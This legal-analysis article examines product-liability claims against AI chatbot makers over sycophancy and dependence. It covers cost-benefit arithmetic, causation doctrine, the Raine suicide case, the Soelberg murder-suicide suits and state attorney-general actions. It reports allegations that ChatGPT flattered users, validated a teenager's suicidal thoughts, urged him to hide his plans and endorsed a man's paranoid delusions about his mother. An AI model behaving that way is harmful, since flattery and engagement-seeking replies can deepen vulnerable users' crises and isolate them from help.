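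Companion apps may also attract people who are already struggling. Chu and colleagues traced which Reddit forums shared users with forums about AI companions. Mental health forums accounted for 40.8% of the connections, and forums about human relationships for 24.5%. Reddit users don't represent everyone who uses these apps, and the overlap doesn't show that the apps caused anyone's problems. But a company that sees such an overlap shouldn't assume all its users can look after themselves.

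### The drawbacks of a cooler chatbot

The cost of retraining a chatbot is often easier to estimate than the effect on users. In the British trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for each of the other versions. An alternative design can therefore be too cold, and a plaintiff would do better to propose one that is friendly but doesn't pretend to need the user.

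Developers should also be careful about measuring this drawback with short trials. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief ratings developers commonly train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. This weakens a defence based on a few days of good user ratings, like those OpenAI relied on before its April 2025 update.

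### A hypothetical balance

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to omit a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the injury's size. The same arithmetic can organise the evidence in a design case. The figures in this example are hypothetical, though the first percentage matches OpenAI's attachment estimate.

A chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 0.15%, or 15,000, rely on it heavily. Each year one in 1,000 of those people suffers a serious injury, and each injury costs $1 million:

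10,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $15 million a year

A safer design would cost $2 million a year and prevent 65% of these losses, saving $9.75 million a year. On these figures the company should adopt it.

But this assumes that the chatbot causes every one of the 15 injuries. If it causes only a tenth of them, and the other people would have come to harm anyway, the design saves $0.975 million and is no longer worth $2 million. The break-even point is about 21%. Changing other assumptions can matter just as much:

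| Change to the example | Harm prevented each year | Balance after costs and lost benefits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.75 million | $7.75 million in favour of the safer design |
| The chatbot causes a tenth of the injuries | $0.975 million | $1.025 million against |
| The safer design prevents 25% of the injuries instead of 65% | $3.75 million | $1.75 million in favour |
| The chatbot causes a tenth, but each injury costs $10 million | $9.75 million | $7.75 million in favour |
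| The chatbot causes them all, but each user loses $1 of enjoyment a year | $9.75 million | $2.25 million against |

The developer's best argument, shown in the last row, is that a tiny loss to each of 10 million people can outweigh a terrible loss to 15. In this example, the safer design fails if the average user would lose more than about 78 cents' worth of benefit a year. A plaintiff can respond by proposing a narrower fix. Most users would lose nothing if the design changed only how the chatbot answers apparent delusions, instead of making every reply less friendly.

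The plaintiff can also dispute the dollar value assigned to an injury. A figure of $1 million is low for a death, since American regulators commonly value preventing one at more than $10 million.

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies about mental health by 65%, but injuries may not have fallen by the same proportion. One bad reply might be enough to hurt someone, or the other replies might have hurt that person anyway. The size of the reduction also depends on which versions the company compares. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The whole result also depends on the one-in-1,000 injury rate, which no study has measured.

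Juries don't have to do this calculation, and they may resent a company that did. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank, on evidence that Ford's managers had weighed the cost of cheap fixes against deaths and injuries. The calculation still helps lawyers see which facts they need to prove.

### Minors

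Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 52% of American teenagers talk to AI companions at least a few times a month. None of the trials described here set out to study children, so experts have to reason from evidence about adults or from individual cases.

Several factors still point towards a stricter result for minors. A 14-year-old is less able than an adult to recognise manipulation or walk away from it, and jurors are likely to put little value on a chatbot's romantic devotion to a child. A company can also restrict the product for minors without changing it for most adults, although it will mistake some adults for minors.

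Suppose that 1 million of the hypothetical chatbot's users are under 18, that 0.3% of them rely on it heavily (twice the original rate), and that one in 200 of those heavy users is seriously injured each year. That again makes 15 injuries and $15 million in losses, but among a tenth as many users. Suppose also that settings for teenagers cost $0.5 million a year and prevent 65% of the losses the chatbot causes. Even if the chatbot causes only a tenth of the injuries, the settings save $0.975 million a year, so they are worth having. The result could reverse again if the settings also took away support that teenagers needed.

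### When the evidence is evenly balanced

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how many of the injuries the chatbot caused. Suppose that, in the original example, two experts disagree and the jurors find them equally convincing. The plaintiff's expert says that the chatbot caused 30% of the injuries, so the safer design would have saved about $2.9 million and was worth its $2 million cost. The developer's expert says that it caused 10%, so the safer design would have saved less than $1 million and wasn't worth the cost.

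If the evidence on risk and utility is evenly balanced, a plaintiff in Texas or New York loses because he bears the burden of proof. In California, *Barker* shifts that burden to the developer once the plaintiff shows that the design caused his injury, so the developer loses a strict liability claim on the same evidence. The plaintiff still bears the burden on any negligence claim there, so the same jury could find the design defective without finding the company negligent.

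This rule gives a developer in California a good reason to run experiments that outsiders can't. OpenAI or Google could compare two versions of a chatbot across millions of consenting users, measuring dependence and distress over months instead of approval after a single reply. If the company found no difference in either, it would have strong evidence for its design. It would find it hard to show that users benefited if it had recorded only how long they stayed.

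## Proving causation in the ChatGPT cases

A jury can find a chatbot's design defective and still decide that the defect didn't injure the plaintiff. Suppose the man who gave up his blood-pressure tablets has a stroke, and his expert shows that the chatbot praises bad decisions far more often than a feasible alternative design would. If he had already made up his mind and would have ignored any advice to ring his doctor, he loses because the praise made no difference.

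California requires the defect to have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's pattern jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A defect ordinarily isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

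That last condition concerns the defect, not the product as a whole. In *Soule*, General Motors argued that the collision would have broken Terri Soule's ankles even in a car without the alleged flaws. The Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should have told the jury that, if this was true, the flaws were not a substantial factor in her injuries, though it considered the omission harmless. A developer can similarly ask for an instruction that flattery didn't cause the injury if the user would have come to the same harm with a chatbot that didn't flatter him.

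Causation is easy to prove for some missing safety features. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), the case about the bus passenger thrown from her seat, the court let jurors use their own experience to decide whether a grab bar would have stopped her fall. But few jurors know from experience whether a different reply from ChatGPT would have changed what a suicidal teenager did.

### General and specific causation

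In drug and chemical cases, courts distinguish general causation, whether the product can cause this type of injury, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. A chatbot plaintiff has to prove both for the alleged defect. If the defect is flattery, for example, the plaintiff must show that flattery can contribute to a suicide and that it was a substantial factor in the suicide in question.

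When researchers have good figures on how common an injury is, experts can use them to estimate specific causation. If the injury is R times as common among people exposed to a danger as among similar people who weren't, the chance that the danger caused a typical exposed person's injury is

(R − 1) / R

This passes 50% when R is greater than 2, so in 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law required families suing over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin to show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

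In a design case, the result depends on which groups the expert compares. Suppose that researchers had these (hypothetical) figures:

| Group | Serious injuries per million people each year |
|---|---|
| People who use no chatbot | 10 |
| Users of a less flattering chatbot | 24 |
| Users of the flattering chatbot | 30 |

Injuries are three times as common among users of the flattering chatbot as among people who use no chatbot, so there is a 67% chance that the chatbot caused a typical user's injury. But injuries are only 1.25 times as common among its users as among users of the less flattering chatbot, so there is a 20% chance that the flattery caused the injury. With these figures, a plaintiff could prove that the chatbot probably hurt him but not that the alleged defect did.

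The formula treats the plaintiff as an average user. It can also understate causation if a design prevents some injuries while causing others. Evidence about the individual can therefore change the conclusion about causation. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about whether a diabetes drug caused bladder cancer, a California appeals court held that an expert did not have to rule out every other possible cause. A psychiatrist testifying about a suicide could rely on the same principle.

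Nobody has published figures like these for chatbots, so the current cases depend heavily on individual evidence, which is better suited to proving specific causation than general causation.

### When a suicide breaks the causal chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and the death. A California appeals court set out the main exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person couldn't control the impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable even if the person could have resisted.

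This exception fits a user whose chatbot allegedly drove him into psychosis better than it fits one who calmly discussed his death for months. The rule about intended distress probably doesn't help either user, because a company can want people to keep talking without wanting to distress them.

Under a more recent Restatement, on liability for physical and emotional harm, the test is instead whether the harm was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. If a chatbot's design is defective because it endorses suicidal thinking, a user's suicide is the risk the company should have designed against, and it would be odd to excuse the company because that risk occurred. Families have the better argument on this point, but no appeals court has yet applied either rule to a chatbot.

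The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that four of the first eight coordinated suits, though not *Raine*, also allege a violation of California's criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The requirement that the act be deliberate is a serious obstacle if the encouragement was emergent behaviour, because the plaintiffs would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intent.

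### The design choices alleged in *Raine*

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025 at age 16. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and then his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it validated those thoughts, discouraged him from relying on his family, and answered questions about methods.

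The plaintiffs bring seven claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman, including strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Some of those choices fit a design claim better than others, and the plaintiffs need to link each one to the death separately.

| Alleged choice | How it fits a design claim | What would link it to Adam's death |
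|---|---|---|
| Heightened sycophancy | Well, as a trained tendency in every copy of a version | Proof that a less agreeable model would have answered differently when it mattered |
| Memory of intimate details | Well, because OpenAI could have limited it | Proof that the stored details made the replies more harmful |
| Human-like mannerisms | Well, on Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* | Proof that attachment to ChatGPT kept him from people who could have helped |
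| Pressing users to continue conversations | Well, though only training records could show that OpenAI rewarded it | Proof that he would have stopped sooner, and been safer |
| Availability at all hours | Poorly, because it is also one of the main benefits | Proof that a limit on use would have changed the outcome |
| Replacing refusals with continued conversation | Well, because the earlier rule is a possible alternative design | Proof that the model followed the new rule, and that a refusal would have led him to seek help |
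| Rushed safety testing | Poorly, because it concerns conduct and suits negligence better | Proof that longer testing would have found the danger and changed the release |

Edelson PC makes an unusually specific allegation about refusals. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly instructed ChatGPT to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care" instead. The complaint says that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language.

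The timing is suggestive but proves little by itself. OpenAI made both changes to its Model Spec, and the model Adam was using may not have changed on the same day. His condition may also have been worsening for other reasons, which would have increased both his use of ChatGPT and his messages about self-harm. The family needs evidence that the later version of the model answered the same messages differently.

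### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot he had raised his dose of a medicine that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people.

This helps OpenAI if the evidence shows that he would probably have died when he did even without the alleged defects. It doesn't help much if the defects made an existing danger worse, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. A tendency to validate suicidal thoughts is also dangerous precisely for users with a history of them.

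By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which may be the company's strongest fact. A jury could conclude that he had repeatedly rejected good advice and that one more referral would have made no difference.

But the number of referrals doesn't show when ChatGPT made them or what followed. The family's original complaint alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If there were about 100 referrals and each answered a flagged message, roughly three-quarters of the flagged messages received none. A crisis number is also much less useful if the next reply makes help seem pointless. The parents allege that when Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. Of the replies in the complaint, this one perhaps bears most clearly on causation, because a different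 answer might have led his family to intervene.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using the service for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. Under the terms, users also relied on ChatGPT at their own risk.

The terms of use are weak evidence about causation. A company can foresee that teenagers will break a rule, and under section 18 of the Third Restatement, contractual disclaimers generally don't defeat a product liability claim for personal injury. Breaking the terms could still reduce the damages, though a jury would judge a 16-year-old by the standard for someone his age.

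Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, and that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note. The first point answers the misuse defence well. The second directs the jury's attention to the hours when a safer reply might have mattered most, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT's replies caused his death.

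### What the logs can prove

OpenAI said the complaint quoted Adam's conversations selectively, and it filed transcripts with the court under seal. A full log could settle some disputes, such as whether his suicidal thoughts came before ChatGPT's validation of them, whether the referrals stopped as the conversations got longer, and whether he told the chatbot things he had kept from everyone else.

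A chat log can't show what the user would have done after a different reply. It also leaves out the user's life offline, so experts would need medical records and interviews with friends and family. Psychiatrists call this kind of investigation a psychological autopsy. It is weak evidence in a lawsuit because the people interviewed already know how the user died, and some of them are plaintiffs.

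Plaintiffs who weren't the user may struggle to get the chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a user's logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was stalking her. She had sued only the week before. A court can act this quickly when someone may be in danger, but a family suing after a death may have to wait for ordinary discovery.

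The plaintiffs' petition to coordinate the suits, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), describes the first eight cases as involving the same version of ChatGPT. The cases share only the model name, GPT-4o, because Adam died before the April 2025 update and Allan Brooks's crisis began after OpenAI had withdrawn that update.

OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's memory on 10 April 2025, the day before Adam died, letting it draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations instead of a shorter list of saved facts. This could have affected only his final conversations, if any. An expert who tested all of his conversations with the newer memory would therefore be testing a different version of ChatGPT from the one he used before that date.

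The expert needs the exact model file, system prompt, stored memories and moderation settings for each important date. Since OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, plaintiffs should ask the court early to order OpenAI to preserve all of this.

With those files, an expert can rerun the conversation from just before a harmful reply, with and without the alleged defect. Comparing the results can establish that the defect probably caused the reply, but not that the reply caused the death.

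Replaying more than one message is less reliable because a different reply from the chatbot would have prompted a different answer from the user. A model can simulate a teenager's answer, but nobody can check whether Adam would have written it.

Survivors can offer better evidence. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that Brooks began to let go of his belief in his mathematical discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was extremely unlikely to be real. This suggests that a franker reply could change his mind. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because he hadn't spent weeks discussing the theory with Gemini, and he may already have had doubts when he asked.

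OpenAI may have the best evidence on general causation. The April 2025 update lasted only a few days, so researchers with access to the company's data could compare signs of crisis among users before, during and after it. They could also compare users who received it early with those who received it late.

ChatGPT has enough users that even a small effect on suicidal conversations could be detectable. Going by the petition's figures, it had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025. OpenAI estimated later that year that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the share was the same in March, that would be 750,000 people a week. Random variation in such a count is only about 900, so a rise of 1%, or 7,500 people, would stand out unless ordinary weekly changes were just as large. But OpenAI's detectors count conversations that seem suicidal, not deaths, and the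 count could rise because a more sycophantic model made people more willing to confide thoughts they already had.

### Flattery or failed safeguards?

The Raines explain Adam's death in two ways. They claim that ChatGPT's sycophancy and attachment-fostering behaviour deepened his despair and isolated him, and that its crisis safeguards failed. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the original complaint alleged that OpenAI had the technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material.

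Some of the most shocking allegations have little to do with flattery. A chatbot that answers a question about suicide methods has failed to refuse, and a cold, blunt chatbot could do the same. Telling a user to confide in the chatbot instead of his family is much closer to engagement-seeking behaviour.

An expert could separate the two explanations by changing the model and the safeguards independently. Suppose the expert replays the moment when a user says that he wants his family to know, 1,000 times in each of four set-ups, and counts how often the chatbot urges secrecy. The results are hypothetical:

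| | Original safeguards | Stronger crisis safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 400 | 40 |
| Less sycophantic model | 120 | 30 |

Reducing sycophancy alone prevents 70% of the harmful replies, and strengthening the safeguards alone prevents 90%. Either change would probably have prevented the reply the user received, so both flaws contributed to it, and OpenAI couldn't escape liability for one by blaming the other.

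If the less sycophantic model had urged secrecy 380 times instead of 120, the sycophancy would have made almost no difference, and only the safeguards claim would survive. The family could still win on that claim, so a verdict for them wouldn't necessarily mean that sycophancy was a design defect or contributed to the death. If the verdict form only asks whether ChatGPT's design was defective and caused the harm, nobody will know which explanation the jurors accepted. A developer that wants to limit a verdict's effect on later cases should ask for a form that lists each alleged defect separately.

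### *Lyons* and harm to someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother. Emily Lyons, representing Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI separately in federal court.

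OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the federal case or pause it while the state case went ahead. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A federal court generally pauses a case in favour of a state one only if the state case will resolve it. Seeborg reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence "is not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging self-harm, as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He didn't decide whether GPT-4o was defective or caused either death.

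The two estates could use much of the same design evidence. Each would argue that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him, and a model trained not to endorse delusions might have saved both him and his mother. A safeguard that detects only signs of suicide might not have saved either of them if his messages were about his mother until the end.

The causal chains differ. The chain for Adams's estate includes another person's crime, which often relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts, the crime doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if its likelihood is one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. So the estate has to show that violence against someone a user fears was a foreseeable result of affirming his paranoia. It doesn't have to show that Adams used ChatGPT herself, because California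 has extended strict product liability to bystanders since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969).

Soelberg's estate has to connect ChatGPT to his suicide, which came just after he killed his mother, Adams. OpenAI could argue that he died because of what he had done, and that his crime should prevent or reduce any recovery. The estate could answer that the same delusion led to both deaths. Adams did nothing wrong, so her estate faces no comparable argument about fault.

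Other suits concern how a company responded to a danger its systems detected. Seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). The families also allege that ChatGPT was defective. To win on the failure to report, they wouldn't need to prove that ChatGPT flattered the shooter, but they would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that the police would probably have prevented the attack. California recognised such a duty for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), but a chatbot company doesn't have the same relationship with its users.

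### Where JCCP 5431 stands

Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI on 3 February 2026. OpenAI had supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, had opposed it. The order recommended San Francisco as the site and put every case on hold, including *Raine*, the oldest, until a judge took over the proceeding.

| Case | Where filed | Number |
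|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | San Francisco | CGC-25-628528 |
| *Lacey* | San Francisco | CGC-25-630808 |
| *Enneking* | San Francisco | CGC-25-630809 |
| *Irwin* | San Francisco | CGC-25-630811 |
| *First County Bank* | San Francisco | CGC-25-631477 |
| *Fox* | Los Angeles | 25STCV32379 |
| *Shamblin* | Los Angeles | 25STCV32382 |
| *Madden* | Los Angeles | 25STCV32383 |
| *Brooks* | Los Angeles | 25STCV32386 |
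| *Gray* | Los Angeles | 26STCV00988 |
| *DeCruise* | San Diego | 26CU003118C |
| *Jacquez* | Alameda | 26CV165635 |

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

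The group had reached 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, or set a trial date.

Coordination lets the plaintiffs share the expensive work on defect and general causation. In their petition, they estimated that the first eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. But the coordinated cases aren't a class action. Each plaintiff still has to prove specific causation, and psychosis in a 30-year-old raises different medical questions from the suicide of a 16-year-old.

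The newer cases also involve newer models. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the suit by Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before the death, so Mathias's last conversations were almost certainly with another model. Proof that GPT-4o was sycophantic in early 2025 wouldn't show how that other model behaved.

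### What the state attorneys general have to prove

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. With Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts are now considering similar claims.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they weren't. Bernard and Hendrix list the alleged signs that OpenAI's commitment to safety was false, including its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim about tests of autonomous agents.

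A deception claim concerns what the company told people. State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties and court orders over a misleading statement without proving that it injured anyone. The state doesn't have to identify a reasonable alternative design, weigh the product's risks against its benefits, or show that a reply caused a death. The penalties can be large, as in a New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta in March 2026.

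In these cases, the states cite sycophancy, along with ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. If OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while its own tests showed that the chatbot endorsed teenagers' delusions, the assurance could be deceptive even if no teenager had yet been harmed.

The states still have to identify particular statements and prove that they were misleading. OpenAI can argue that phrases like "trustworthy and reliable" are too vague for anyone to take as a factual promise, or that it disclosed the risks in its system cards. Even if a state won, a family would still have to prove that ChatGPT had a design defect and that the defect caused the harm. But the states can demand internal documents too, and any sycophancy tests that become public in their cases could help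 the families' experts.
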